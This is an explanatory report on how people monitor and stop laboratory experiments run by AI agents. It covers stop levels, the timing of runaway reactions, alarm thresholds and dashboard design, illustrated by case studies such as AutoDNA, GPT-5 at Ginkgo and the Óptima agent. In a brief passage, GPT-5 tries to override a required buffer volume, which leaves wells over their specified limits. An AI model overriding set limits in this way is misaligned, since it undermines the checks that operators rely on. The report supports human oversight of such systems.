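# Monitoring and stopping AI-directed laboratory experiments while they run

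## How AI-directed experiments run and what can be stopped

In a self-driving laboratory, software chooses the experiments, automated instruments carry them out, and the results guide the next choice. In many of the newer ones, the software that chooses is a large language model, the kind of AI that underlies chatbots. Researchers call such a model an agent when it decides on actions and carries them out through software tools. An agent can use distant instruments through a cloud laboratory, an automated laboratory that runs experiments submitted over the internet. *AutoLabs*, a paper on agents for chemistry, gives the Coscientist system as an example. Its GPT-4 planner broke a synthesis goal into steps, looked up the hardware documentation and sent commands to cloud laboratories and to liquid handlers, which are robots that dispense measured volumes.

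Such runs can take hours or days, often with nobody at the bench. Meanwhile, a pump can clog, a mixture can heat up faster than planned, or a mistake in the recipe can turn up after the robots have started. An operator can then stop the run in several ways, because the experiment exists in several places at once: a plan in the model's output, a queue of steps on a server, settings in the instruments, and a mixture in a vessel. Stopping one of these may not stop the others.

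### From the model to the flask

For example, a flask on a heater might hold one chemical while a pump feeds in a second over an hour and a stirrer mixes them. The two chemicals react and give off heat. An agent has decided that the mixture should be at 60 °C during the feed.

The model outputs that decision as text, usually a few lines of code or a structured file. The text goes to the orchestrator, the software that schedules the experiment's steps and sends commands to the instruments. The orchestrator may delay the step until the heater and the pump are free. A driver then translates a general command such as "set temperature to 60" into the message that this particular make of heater accepts. Finally, the instrument controller, a small computer inside the heater, warms the liquid to 60 °C by repeatedly checking the thermometer and switching the heating element on or off.

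AutoDNA, a laboratory for DNA and RNA experiments at Shanghai Jiao Tong University, has much the same layers under other names. *An AI-native experimental laboratory for autonomous biomolecular engineering* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes one agent that plans the procedure, another that writes the code, and a hardware executor that schedules and runs the code based on the instruments' live status. The code calls "atomic services", each a single action by an instrument. A thermal cycler, which holds small tubes at set temperatures, has two: set_temp and start. In a test for a particular genetic sequence, the program set the cycler to 39 °C and ran it for five minutes. If the agents had crashed during that time, the tubes would presumably have stayed warm.

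A stop can act at any of these levels. In the flask example the effects are roughly as follows.

| Where the stop acts | What ends | What carries on |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent | New decisions and new commands from the model | Steps already in the queue, the pump, the heater |
| Orchestrator | Steps that have not started | The feed in progress, unless the orchestrator also sends the pump a stop command |
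| Driver | One instrument's current action, if the driver has a command for that | All the other instruments |
| Instrument controller | The pump motor or the heating element | The reaction between chemicals already in the flask |
| Power supply | Everything on that circuit, which may include the stirrer and the cooling | The reaction, now perhaps without stirring or cooling |

No command acts on the reaction directly. It ends when the reactants run out, or when something cools the mixture, dilutes it, or adds a substance that quenches the reaction.

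A stop further down the chain depends on less software, so it is more likely to work when something has already failed. It also gives less control over the shutdown. The orchestrator holds the recipe and can shut the instruments down in a sensible order, which a power switch cannot do. The stop at the top is easy to overestimate, because closing the agent's session ends only the model's part in the experiment unless someone has arranged for it to do more.

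### Pause, cancel, abort, emergency stop

A pause is a command that suspends a run so that it can resume later. In the example, the pump stops, the heater stays at 60 °C and the stirrer keeps turning. The chemical already in the flask keeps reacting, so after a long enough pause the mixture no longer matches what the recipe assumes.

Cancelling removes waiting work or ends a run at its next planned stopping point. If a recipe has two feeds and the first is under way, cancelling deletes the second and lets the first finish. This suits a user who has changed her mind about the experiment. It is the wrong command for an overheating flask, because the pump will deliver the rest of its dose.

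An abort is a software command that ends a run at once and starts a shutdown sequence: pump off, heater off, cooling on, stirrer still turning. Someone has to have written that sequence beforehand and got the order right. The software also has to be working when the command comes. (Communication standards for laboratory instruments define some of these commands formally.)

An emergency stop, typically a red button, lets a person stop dangerous equipment by overriding normal control, without going through the orchestrator. In a crude installation it cuts the power to everything, so the stirrer and cooling stop along with the pump, and a hot mixture is left standing. Designers must therefore decide what the button switches off and what it leaves running. Machinery standards sort these stops into categories by how and when they cut the power.

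When there is a hazard, all four commands are meant to bring about a safe state, a condition of equipment and materials in which the hazard is absent or contained. The flask is in a safe state when the feed is off and the contents are either cool or have nothing left to react. Switching everything off may not achieve this. An interlock is a mechanism in hardware or software that blocks or ends an action when a set condition is not met. It can start moving the equipment to a safe state without a person, for instance by switching off the pump when the flask goes above 75 °C.

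### Agents that decide each step and scripts that run alone

The effect of stopping an AI agent depends on whether it is still making decisions. Some agents read each result before issuing the next command, while others write a fixed script that runs without them.

The Model Hardware Standard, a specification for connecting agents to physical devices, supports both ways of working. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began it with the HHMI Janelia Research Campus and has opened a research preview to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers. The standard centres on a common form of driver with simple commands such as read ("get temperature") and write ("set temperature"). Users add notes in ordinary language about things the code does not show, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses these to produce a reference file that lists what the device can measure, what an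 agent can adjust and which safety limits the system will enforce. An agent can then operate the device through the Model Context Protocol (a common way of connecting models to outside tools), a command line or code files.

For long tasks, or tasks in which the devices have to move faster than the model can reason, the agent chains driver commands together in a code file, which the devices then carry out without it. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude repeatedly adjusted a laser and checked through a camera how the beam had moved. It then wrote a script that aligned the laser as a single command, with no reasoning at each step. Interrupting the model while such a script is running would not by itself affect the laser, so someone would have to stop the script or the device.

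In a nearly opposite arrangement at the University of Washington, PhD student Zihao Song used the standard to have an agent supervise a qPCR, a procedure that copies a stretch of DNA through repeated cycles of heating and cooling. The agent watched the curves that show how much DNA there is and halted the procedure at the right moment. This stop depended on the agent, so it would not have happened if the agent had stopped working.

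The enforced limits are a kind of interlock that applies to a device's settings. A ceiling of 80 °C on a heater's setting blocks a command to go to 120 °C, but it does not stop a flask from overheating through its own reaction while the setting still reads 60 °C. Anthropic's announcement describes no separate command to stop or abort. A stop can be sent as an ordinary write, such as "set pump rate to zero", but that needs a working driver and connection, and a rig with six devices may need six writes in the right order. The agent may also misjudge what has gone wrong. Researchers at Genentech, a biotechnology company, had to guide Claude to recognise that errors in a protein assay came from foam in the samples and not from a software bug. An unsupervised agent that made this mistake would probably keep correcting its code when it should halt the run.

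Others besides Anthropic give agents direct access to instruments. The review *Artificial intelligence and automation in enzyme engineering* describes an automated enzyme engineering facility where agents use the same Model Context Protocol to read instrument status and act on the physical work.

### GPT-5 and 36,000 protein reactions

Smith, Wong and colleagues, in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, describe a six-month campaign in which OpenAI's GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo Bioworks' cloud laboratory in Boston to lower the cost of cell-free protein synthesis, which makes proteins in a mixture of cell contents instead of in living cells. The best recipe cost $422 per gram of protein, compared with $698 for the best published one. Smith and colleagues report 480 plates and 29,527 reaction mixtures for the six rounds of design, and more than 580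 plates and 36,000 mixtures in total, but OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) gives the larger figures for the six rounds.

GPT-5 controlled only the first step in running each experiment, which was to write a structured file specifying the contents of a plate with 384 small wells. A validation program checked the layout, the controls and the permitted volumes. Other software then converted the file into a run for Catalyst, Ginkgo's orchestrator, which moved the plate between carts that each carried one instrument. Ginkgo's staff wrote all the Catalyst protocols, so people had decided in advance how the machines would handle the wells' contents.

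After filling a plate, the robots took a short fluorescence reading as a quality check and put the plate in an incubator at 30 °C, generally for 20 hours and sometimes for up to 30 when the laboratory was busy. GPT-5 received no data until after the final measurement, so any decision to stop an experiment during incubation would have had to come from Ginkgo.

Two of the 480 plates had serious design flaws, which the team discovered only after the plates had run. In one, GPT-5 had tried to override the required volume of a base buffer to make room for other ingredients, and the wells ended up with more liquid than the specification allowed. In the other, an error in converting nanolitres to microlitres left glucose and ribose as the only ingredients from the design in each well, and the reactions made no protein. The quality check before incubation was the natural point to stop a bad plate,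 but it was meant to confirm that the reference samples and the cell extract were present. A plate that lacked most of its other ingredients would probably have passed, so nobody had reason to stop the run, although they could have. The error wasted a plate's worth of reagents and some incubator time.

In materials laboratories, too, researchers cannot always observe an experiment while it runs. At the A-Lab, an autonomous laboratory in Berkeley, they currently know what went into the furnace and what came out but not the reactions in between, according to Scientific American's *The lab never sleeps. Can the science keep up?* A new furnace system will track the synthesis moment by moment, so that experiments can be adjusted while they run.

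### AutoDNA's eight-day run

AutoDNA's agents do more of the work than GPT-5 did at Ginkgo, since they also write the code that moves the instruments. In the most demanding demonstration, the system stored a short text in DNA and read it back. The 2025 preprint by Wu and colleagues reports that this took 162.9 hours, 25 instruments and 9,365 hardware steps, and that people only refilled reagents. *Nature* published a later version with a longer run on 4 November 2026. *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江庆龄, 2026) reports 11,382 hardware operations for that run. It lasted about 203.5 hours, and people mainly cleared away waste at intervals and topped up supplies when the system prompted them, according to *刚刚，上海交大AI原生实验室AutoDNA登上Nature* (新浪网, 2026). That is close to one operation a minute for eight and a half days. The phrase "without human intervention" in the preprint's abstract needs some qualification,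 because people built and configured the laboratory and prepared the reagents, and a few equipment failures needed human help, as Turner points out in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (2026).

The system can pause a run on its own. In one trial, three users submitted experiments at the same time, and two of the experiments needed the same heater. The hardware executor paused the one that could not use the heater, the code-writing agent rewrote the step for an available thermal cycler, and the run continued. Wu and colleagues present this as a way to share instruments, and they do not describe a way for a person to pause a run when they see something going wrong.

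Sharing equipment also makes experiments harder to stop. To save time, the executor merges similar procedures into one program so that a multichannel pipette can handle them all in a single movement. In one case this cut 1,434.7 minutes of work to 398.7. To end one of the merged experiments, an operator has to separate it from the others first or stop them all. Ginkgo's Catalyst also runs many workflows at once on the same set of carts, so stopping a shared instrument could delay other people's plates.

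### What a stop has to protect

A stop may have to protect people in the room, the equipment, the samples and, when the product is a dangerous chemical or organism, the public. These aims can conflict. An emergency stop on a robot arm may save someone's hand but ruin the plate the arm was carrying. Keeping an incubator on during an alarm preserves the samples, but it is sensible only if the incubator is not the source of the danger. Only the samples and their cost were at stake with the two flawed plates at Ginkgo, so a cancel command would have been enough.

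A run can endanger the public even when all the equipment works correctly and no interlock trips. *Automated Laboratory Security Tiers*, a framework for assessing the biosecurity risks of automated laboratories, notes that remote operation gives access to people who could not physically reach the instruments, and that linked instruments could carry out a workflow, such as synthesizing a pathogen, that no single instrument could. Stopping such a run partway may leave hazardous material in a tube, which somebody must then contain or destroy to reach a safe state.

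AutoDNA tests its generated code in a simulation before running it on the hardware. In one experiment, this caught an attempt to measure fluorescence before the sample was in the instrument. This check finds errors of execution, but a harmful experiment with correct code would pass it. For this reason, James Zou of Stanford University, in a commentary that Turner quotes, separates operational safety from biosecurity and wants laboratories to screen proposed experiments before they start. Screening does not address what happens once a run is under way. Turner also relays an exchange from *Nature*'s news coverage in which the synthetic biologist Julius Lucks objected that the person who sets up an AutoDNA experiment is then out of the loop and cannot keep track of it. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's creators, replied that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, including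 explicit human authorisation and the ability to monitor and pause experiments in progress. Chen treats that ability as an additional guardrail, which suggests that the builders have not yet put it in place for this purpose.

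## How much time there is to stop a run

The ability to pause an experiment, which Chen proposes for AutoDNA, prevents harm only if the pause takes effect soon enough. Any stop has to meet this condition:

sensing + detection + decision + command + shutdown < process safety time

The stopping time runs from a dangerous deviation to the safe state. The process safety time runs from the same deviation to the harmful event if nothing is done. If a reactor's cooling fails at 2:00 and the vessel bursts at 2:20, the process safety time is 20 minutes.

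Engineers start counting the available time at different moments. The definition in EEMUA's *Process Safety Time*, taken from the international standard IEC 61508-2, starts with the failure in the process or its control system. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, starts at the trip point, the reading at which an interlock acts, because the time of the original failure may be unknown. If the reactor reaches its trip point at 2:08, he would count 12 minutes. Either method works if the stopping time is counted from the same moment as the available time. Comparing a response that starts at 2:08 with the full 20 minutes would overstate the available time by eight minutes.

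### Where the time goes

Sensing delay is the time before a change in the experiment shows up in a reading. A thermometer inside a thick sleeve lags behind the liquid around it, and software receives no new data between samples. The control program described in *An Automated Magnetron Sputtering Chamber for Ferroelectric Thin Film Deposition* (2026) usually logs its readings once a minute. That is enough for depositions that last half an hour to several hours, but anyone relying on the log could learn of a fault almost a minute late.

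Detection is the time until a person or program recognises that the readings are abnormal, and it depends largely on the threshold. *Functional Safety* (Bureau of Indian Standards, 2008), which reproduces the international standard IEC 61511-2, places the threshold outside the normal operating range but below the hazardous value, allowing for measurement error and the system's response. A threshold close to the normal range gives earlier warning but more false alarms.

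Deciding how to respond is often the slowest part of stopping a run. A program can compare a temperature with a limit in a fraction of a second, but a person has to notice the alarm, work out what is wrong and choose a response. *Alarms with Operator Response as an Independent Protection Layer*, from The Petro Solutions, gives 10 to 15 minutes as the typical minimum for an operator who can act from the control room. A chemist who has to drive to the laboratory needs longer. According to *Can Your Operators Respond Quickly Enough to Safety Alarms?*, a disproportionate share of process safety incidents have involved actions that did not go as planned or came too late.

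An AI agent may decide faster than a person, but the experiment continues while the agent reasons. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robots that use learned models, points out that a robot's target can become outdated before the robot acts on it. Similarly, an agent that thinks for a minute about how much cooling to apply may choose an amount that was right a minute earlier.

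The command then has to reach the device through the orchestrator, the network and the driver. This normally takes little time, unless the command waits in a queue behind other work.

Shutdown lasts from the arrival of the command until the equipment reaches a safe state. A relay cuts off a pump motor almost at once, but a valve needs time to close and a hot vessel needs time to cool. Penkov, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Agent-authored deposition recipes for X-ray multilayer mirrors* that shutdown took about 30 seconds in a sputtering system, which deposits thin films in a vacuum. How quickly a process must shut down also depends on the hazard. According to the Bureau of Indian Standards guidelines, cutting the flow of steam to below 10% within a minute may be enough in some heating processes, while other processes need a tight shut-off within a few seconds.

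### How much margin to leave

All these times vary, so engineers plan for the slowest case. *Configuring the safety program*, a manual for industrial controllers, requires the maximum response time to be shorter than the process safety time. The OPC Foundation's definition of *safety function response time* also allows for errors or failures in the safety function itself.

A common rule of thumb is that the response should take less than half the process safety time. The reason given in a post on the Instrumentation Tools forum page *Interlock System Response Time* is the uncertainty in the process safety time. Dearden treats the margin as an allowance for ageing, since valves begin to stick and deposits slow sensors. He calculates that the rule allows for the response time growing by about 7% a year, compounded, over ten years. He considers this high and suggests 0.5% a year for electrical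 switches and 2% for valves and sensors in clean conditions. At 2%, a 30-second shutdown would take about 37 seconds after ten years. He accepts a narrower margin where little slowing is likely.

Dearden's method suits a plant that makes the same product for years. In a self-driving laboratory the recipe may change every day, and the process safety time changes with it. Ageing then probably adds less uncertainty than the recipe changes do, and half the process safety time is a reasonable limit, though somewhat arbitrary.

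### A runaway reaction

Thermal runaway begins when a reaction produces heat faster than the vessel loses it. The extra heat warms the mixture, which speeds up the reaction and produces still more heat. *Chemical reaction hazards and the risk of thermal runaway*, a leaflet from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, gives the rule of thumb that the reaction rate doubles with every 10 °C rise. Heat loss grows only linearly with temperature, so it can't keep up with heat production.

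Chemists estimate the time available with the time to maximum rate (TMR), which is how long the reaction takes to reach its fastest heat release if no heat escapes:

TMR = cp·R·T² / (q·Ea)

- cp is the specific heat capacity, the energy that warms one kilogram of the mixture by one kelvin, in J/(kg K).
- R is the gas constant, 8.314 J/(mol K).
- T is the starting temperature in kelvins.
- q is the heat that the reaction releases at that temperature, in watts per kilogram.
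- Ea is the activation energy, in J/mol, which determines how steeply the reaction rate climbs with temperature.

If a mixture at 100 °C (373 K) has a specific heat cp of 2000 J/(kg K), an activation energy Ea of 100 kJ/mol and a heat release rate q of 10 W/kg, it begins to warm at q/cp, or 0.005 °C per second. A rise of RT²/Ea, here 11.6 °C, makes the reaction about 2.7 times as fast. At the initial warming rate, this rise would take about 39 minutes, which is the time to maximum rate (TMR). The mixture actually warms faster and faster, so it is out of control by then.

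The same mixture releases more heat if it starts hotter. The table calculates q using the Arrhenius equation, the standard formula for how reaction rates depend on temperature. The last column is for a stop that takes 390 seconds: 60 to detect the problem, 300 for a person to respond and 30 to shut down.

| Starting temperature | Heat release (q) | TMR | Share of the TMR used by the stop |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
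| 60 °C | 0.2 W/kg | 25 hours | under 1% |
| 100 °C | 10 W/kg | 39 minutes | 17% |
| 110 °C | 23 W/kg | 18 minutes | 37% |
| 120 °C | 52 W/kg | 8 minutes | 78% |
| 130 °C | 110 W/kg | 4 minutes | 159% |

At 100 °C the person has about half an hour to spare. At 120 °C they have less than two minutes, and at 130 °C the stop comes almost two and a half minutes too late. The stop breaks the 50% rule at about 114 °C and above.

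Five minutes is also a quick response by the standards of industrial control rooms. If the person took ten minutes, the stop would come too late at 120 °C. An interlock that needs no human decision would cut the total to about 90 seconds, well under half the time available even at 130 °C.

Detection may also take longer than the assumed 60 seconds. If the alarm sounds when the mixture is 5 °C too hot, a runaway that starts at 100 °C takes more than 13 minutes to trigger it, because the mixture warms slowly at first. A runaway that starts at 120 °C takes about 160 seconds. Adding the 330 seconds for response and shutdown gives about 490 seconds, almost the same as the TMR of 499 seconds.

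### When the estimate is wrong

The formula assumes that no heat escapes, that the mixture has a uniform temperature and that a single reaction produces all the heat. It also assumes a zero-order reaction, one that does not slow down as the reactants run out. *The Thermal Risk of Autocatalytic Decompositions* (Dien, Fierz and colleagues, 1994) considers the error from this last assumption small for very exothermic reactions, which become hot before they have used up much material. It considers the assumption of no heat loss realistic for reactors of more than a cubic metre without effective cooling. A small flask loses heat more easily, so a runaway in one would take longer or might not happen.

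Other errors make the estimate too long. The process safety time is shorter than the TMR if the solvent boils over or the pressure breaks the vessel before the reaction reaches its maximum rate. Dien and colleagues also found that errors of 1% in the activation energies could shift the result by up to 15%. Mettler Toledo, which sells instruments for measuring these values on a few milligrams of material, advises estimating the TMR for the worst case.

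The formula is least reliable for autocatalytic reactions, which produce their own catalyst. After a cooling failure, such a mixture stays at a nearly constant temperature for a while and then heats up sharply, so a temperature alarm gives almost no warning. A TMR calculated from the low initial heat release would be too long. Using the maximum heat release instead makes the estimate much too short, which is safe but could rule out workable processes.

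Pausing an autocatalytic reaction by cooling it also has limited effect, because the catalyst that has already formed remains in the mixture. Dien and colleagues heated 2,4-dinitrophenol to 240 °C, cooled it and heated it again. It then decomposed sooner than a fresh sample did, and its total heating time before decomposition was nearly the same as without the break. An operator who cools such a mixture and later resumes the run has only the time that was left when the cooling began.

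### Why switching off the heater is not enough

The TMR formula has no term for a heater, so the 39 minutes at 100 °C are the time left with the heater already off and the reaction itself supplying the heat. Switching off the heater is still sensible, since extra heat would shorten that time, but it ends a runaway only if the flask then loses heat faster than the reaction produces it.

Stopping the feed helps more when the reaction consumes the chemical as it arrives, since only the unreacted material already in the flask can still produce heat. This works only if the recipe adds the chemical gradually. *Safe-SDL* (2026), a framework for the safety of self-driving laboratories, describes a case in which an AI planner proposed injecting all the catalyst at once. A simulation predicted that the temperature would jump to 300 °C, so the software rejected the command and the planner changed the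 recipe to dropwise addition over 30 minutes. The new recipe produced heat more slowly and also allowed someone to stop the feed partway through, which would not have been possible after a single injection.

If the reaction continues without the heater and the feed, crash cooling (cooling the vessel as hard as possible) may still end it, but the cooling has to keep up with a reaction that releases heat faster as it warms. In the example that starts at 120 °C, the mixture reaches roughly 140 °C during the 390 seconds the stop takes. It then releases about 230 W/kg, over four times as much as at the start. Cooling is also harder in large vessels, because a vessel twice as wide and tall holds eight times as much reacting liquid but has only four times the surface to lose heat through.

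Quenching means adding a liquid that cools and dilutes the mixture. If the operator stirs an equal mass of solvent at 20 °C, with the same heat capacity, into the mixture at 140 °C, the temperature falls to 80 °C. The reaction is about 140 times slower at that temperature, and the dilution at least halves the heat released per kilogram. Together, these effects lengthen the time to maximum rate (TMR) from about two minutes to about seven hours. An inhibitor, a substance that stops the reaction chemically, can also end a runaway.

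However, the quench liquid has to mix with the reactants, and HSE's *Quench Systems* calls quenching questionable when a failed stirrer caused the runaway. The vessel also needs room for the added liquid and any foam, and the quench may permanently ruin the reactants. Dumping the mixture into a separate tank of quench liquid avoids the need for extra room in the vessel. A laboratory flask would need a suitable outlet or pump for this, fitted before the run.

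### Fast and slow hazards

The same reasoning applies to other hazards. Under the 50% rule, the 390-second stop is suitable if the process safety time is at least 13 minutes. If a person needs 10 to 15 minutes to respond, the minimum rises to 23 to 33 minutes. The 90-second automatic stop is suitable for hazards with a process safety time of three minutes or more. Faster hazards also need faster sensors and shutdowns.

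A robot arm moving at half a metre per second covers 10 centimetres in a fifth of a second, so only an automatic stop can prevent a collision at that distance. *Safe-SDL* describes a rule in the Safe-ROS system that a robot must stop within a set time whenever a sensor detects an obstacle inside a safety radius. The system's developers use software to check that the control program meets this rule for every sequence of inputs in their model.

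High voltage can injure a person on contact, which leaves no time to detect the contact and prevent the injury. The interlock therefore has to act earlier, for example by cutting the supply and discharging stored energy before anyone can reach the terminals. Flash Joule heating, which makes materials with a burst of current, can exceed 3000 K within milliseconds. *Safe-SDL* calls human monitoring fundamentally inadequate for such processes and recommends limiting the available energy so that a failure can do less damage.

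A growing culture usually leaves enough time for a person to stop the run. One that doubles every 30 minutes takes five hours to grow a thousandfold. The time available to stop a gas build-up depends on how fast the gas leaks. Hydrogen can burn in air at a concentration of about 4%. If it leaked at one litre a minute into an unventilated enclosure of one cubic metre and mixed evenly, it would reach this level in about 40 minutes, and someone nearby could deal with it. At ten litres a minute it would take about four minutes, so an automatic valve should close the supply.

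Some hazards develop slowly at first and then speed up. *Thermal runaway of Lithium-ion batteries employing LiN(SO2F)2-based concentrated electrolytes* describes tests in which self-heating is defined as starting when a cell warms by 0.02 °C per minute, and thermal runaway when it warms by 1 °C per second, a rate 3,000 times faster. A person may have time to act on an early warning, but an automatic stop has to be ready in case nobody does.

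Many faults in automated laboratories don't get worse with time. In *Toward Resilient Self-Driving Laboratories through Telerobotic Interventions* (Wu, Vecina Tercero and colleagues, 2026), people used a camera and a remotely controlled robot arm to finish an interrupted vial transfer, replace a missing rack and pick up a dropped vial. An intact vial of salt water can lie on the bench until someone has time to retrieve it, but a broken vial of flammable solvent needs prompt attention.

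There may also be nobody available to decide. If cooling fails at 6 p.m. and nobody is on call, the decision may wait until 8 a.m. the next day. The mixture in the table that starts at 60 °C would reach its maximum rate at about 6:30 that evening, so staff would have over ten hours left to act. A mixture at 100 °C would reach its maximum rate before 7 p.m. on the first evening, so a run at that temperature needs an automatic stop or someone on call who can respond within minutes.

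## What people need to see while an experiment runs

An on-call chemist who has to respond within minutes will usually do so from a screen. At the bench she could see foam, smell solvent or hear a pump straining. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) argue in *Experiment-as-Code Labs* that laboratory safety has traditionally depended on trained people noticing such things. Remote scientists have to rely instead on software interfaces, logs, dashboards and limited telemetry (the measurements and status messages that instruments send as they work). When a device reports an error, somebody notices because the runs behind it are soon held up. Contamination or a drifting sensor produces no error, so it can spoil one run after another in a long queue of AI-generated experiments.

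Yang and colleagues do not measure how often this happens, but a campaign from July 2026 fits their argument. *La Agente Óptima* (Möller, Bai and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent, Óptima, that optimised a light-driven reaction on RoboChem-Flex. This robot pumps small portions of liquid through a lit reactor and measures the product by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR). Late in the campaign, five successive runs yielded 54.5%, 0%, 0%, 45.8% and 0%. The agent's software accepted the zeros as valid because it would have stopped only after five zeros in a row. A technician later told the operators to discard all seven runs from the start of this bad patch onwards. The name of the next campaign mentions refilled stocks, which suggests that the reagents were the problem.

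### The fields of a live dashboard

In the flask example from the first section, a pump feeds in 60 mL over an hour, the temperature is set to 60 °C, and an interlock stops the pump at 75 °C. The table shows what a screen might display 25 minutes into the feed, when the mixture has begun to overheat.

| Field | What the screen might show | Reason for the field |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current step | Feeding, 25 of 60 minutes | The right stop depends on what the equipment is doing |
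| Commanded and measured values | Mixture: 60 °C commanded, 66 °C measured. Feed: 1.0 mL/min commanded, 1.0 mL/min from the weight of the bottle | A setting does not show what actually happened |
| Distance from each limit | 9 °C below the interlock, rising by 0.5 °C a minute | It shows roughly how much time is left |
| Age of each reading | Temperature: 4 seconds. Weight: 70 seconds | An old reading can look normal after conditions have changed |
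| Materials in process | 25 mL fed, some of it still unreacted; 35 mL in the bottle | These can still react, and someone may have to dispose of them |
| Queued work | Two more runs with the same recipe, the first at 3:30 | A fault in the recipe would affect these too |
| Who or what acts next | On-call chemist: decide whether to stop the feed | Otherwise the person and the software may each wait for the other |
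| Stops available now | Stop feed: 2 seconds. Abort and cool to 30 °C: 12 minutes. Emergency stop: at the bench only | The person can choose a stop that will finish in time |

An incubator's displayed temperature may not match the temperature in its chamber. Yang and colleagues cite a manual's instruction to wait at least two hours after the display reaches the set temperature, because the chamber is still stabilising. Sensor drift can also cause a mismatch, so the monitoring screen should show the date of the last calibration. Some incubators send only an alarm signal and no readings. For these, the temperature field should read "not measured" instead of repeating the setting. The screen should also mark each commanded value as "sent" or "confirmed", because after a communication timeout the software may be unable to determine whether the device carried out the command fully, partly or not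 at all.

A run's status is more useful when it shows the measured value and its limit than when it shows only pass or fail. In the RoboChem-Flex campaign, one run was reported as failed, with no error message. The agent repeated the run, which failed again, and then found in the analysis log that the product's signal in the NMR spectrum was 0.215 ppm wide, above the maximum of 0.2 ppm (ppm is the unit of the spectrum's scale). A third attempt passed, with a width of 0.110 ppm and a yield of 45%. If the status had included the width and its limit, the operators would have understood the first failure at once.

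A display can also show this distance as the time left before the interlock acts. For the flask in the table, warming at half a degree a minute, that is 18 minutes. This estimate assumes steady warming, so it is too long for a runaway reaction. The mixture at 100 °C in the previous section starts warming at 0.3 °C a minute. At that rate, a 10 °C rise would take 33 minutes, but it takes only about 22 because the reaction accelerates.

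A limit's reliability also depends on what enforces it. Yang and colleagues point out that many centrifuges physically cannot run with the lid open, while other instruments only raise a flag and rely on the laboratory's software to respond. If that software has crashed, the flag won't trigger a response.

In *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) propose that software mark missing and outdated values, and give the same mark to estimates that fill gaps. Otherwise, a smooth curve drawn across a gap would look like a measurement. How soon a reading becomes outdated depends on how fast the process changes.

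The queue was useful early in the RoboChem-Flex campaign. The first run failed because the NMR instrument rejected a setting, and an older monitoring script then queued a second run with the same setting. The agent saw the second run in the queue and requested a stop.

Such a screen doesn't have to take long to build. Anthropic reports that Song, whose agent supervised the qPCR, also used the Model Hardware Standard to build a dashboard for monitoring his instruments remotely. The drivers' reference files could supply the limits, but someone would still have to enter the materials and time the stops.

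### RoBridge's status report

Óptima reaches the robot through RoBridge, a service on the robot's own computer. Every response from RoBridge includes a short progress report: what it is waiting for (the robot, a technician or the agent), how long the wait has lasted, how long it usually lasts, the most useful next action, and when to ask again. Before the campaign, for example, the report showed 19 vials in place, no runs queued, and the robot waiting for the agent to start a campaign. After the start, it showed that one run was queued and that the robot was preparing itself and was not overdue.

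Naming who must act next prevents a common waste of time, in which a robot sits idle with an empty queue while its remote user assumes it is busy. However, this field in the status report can mislead people after a serious fault. It names the agent, which has to request a technician's visit, even though the fault needs a human at the robot. Someone who glances at the screen may conclude that nobody needs to go to the robot. Separate fields for who must request the visit and who must go to the robot would avoid this.

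The reports that Möller and colleagues reproduce contain no temperatures or pressures, and no indication of how close any reading was to its limit. They help a reader tell whether the robot is stuck, but not whether the experiment is sound. The run with the rejected NMR setting was described as "not overdue" before it failed. The next run to finish counted as a success although the instrument had detected no product.

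### When to call a run late

RoBridge calculates the normal length of a run as the median length of the campaign's completed runs, and gives no figure until enough of them have finished. By default, it reports a run as late only after five times that length, and never while the robot is waiting for a person.

At that setting, a run that normally takes 20 minutes counts as late only after 100 minutes. The 23 runs in the campaign's final record took 47 minutes on average. If the median was similar, a run that hung would have gone unreported for almost four hours, enough time for four more runs. The time limit in the agent's own script was even longer, at six hours per run.

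A high factor does reduce false alarms, which mattered in this campaign because healthy runs could vary widely in length. The liquid could stay in the reactor for 2 to 90 minutes, depending on the recipe. Handling and measuring the sample added about 25 minutes on average, so a healthy run could take about 27 to 115 minutes. After a series of short runs, a factor of three would have labelled a healthy long run as late, and a factor of five is just high enough to avoid this.

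The software could estimate each run's length from its recipe, by adding 25 minutes to the planned reactor time, instead of using a single median for every run. A run with 16 minutes in the reactor should take about 41 minutes, so an alert at twice the expected length would come after 82 minutes. Under RoBridge's rule, it would come after nearly four hours. Doubling the expected length seems to leave enough room for normal variation, since one run with 19 minutes in the reactor took about 54 minutes instead of the expected 44.

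Even the better rule detects only a stalled robot. The runaway reaction that starts at 100 °C reaches its maximum rate in 39 minutes, so hazards need limits on temperature or pressure, whatever factor the rule uses to define lateness.

### When nobody knows whether a run is alive

If the program controlling a run stops without an error message, the stored status can remain "running" indefinitely. RoBridge therefore checks whether the program is still running every time someone requests the status, and also in the background. If the result is unclear, RoBridge reports "unknown" and leaves the run alone. It starts a recovery only after establishing that the run has stopped. Möller and colleagues reason that destroying a live experiment because of a failed check is far worse than being late to diagnose one that has stopped.

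One of their own runs supports this. The agent repeatedly failed to get the run's status, and a general status request returned a server error. It concluded that the connection might be at fault and kept checking. The run eventually gave a yield of 52%, the second highest in the campaign's final record. Another run, submitted while the robot was becoming unreachable, never returned a result. When an operator asked the agent to stop checking, the agent shut down its own monitor and recorded that run as neither completed nor failed. It sent no command to the robot, so only the monitoring stopped.

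Leaving a run alone while its status is unknown is reasonable if nothing dangerous can happen in the meantime. Each RoboChem-Flex run used 0.65 mL of reaction mixture, so the loss was probably small whether the run continued or stopped. If a large flask holds a reaction that could run away, the equipment should stop automatically when the status stays unknown for too long. A dashboard should therefore show how long the status has been unknown, next to the process safety time.

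People in the room may know more than the remote user. RoBridge can display a read-only status panel on the robot's computer that shows the same information the agent receives. The panel would presumably still work if the outside connection failed, but not if RoBridge itself failed.

### Too many alarms

A message is an alarm only if someone has to act on it. Under ANSI/ISA-18.2, the American standard for alarm management in the process industries, about six alarms an hour per operator is very likely acceptable, and about twelve is the most an operator can manage. Ten or more within ten minutes count as a flood. In the last 11 minutes before the 1994 explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, two operators faced 275 alarms, according to HSE's investigation.

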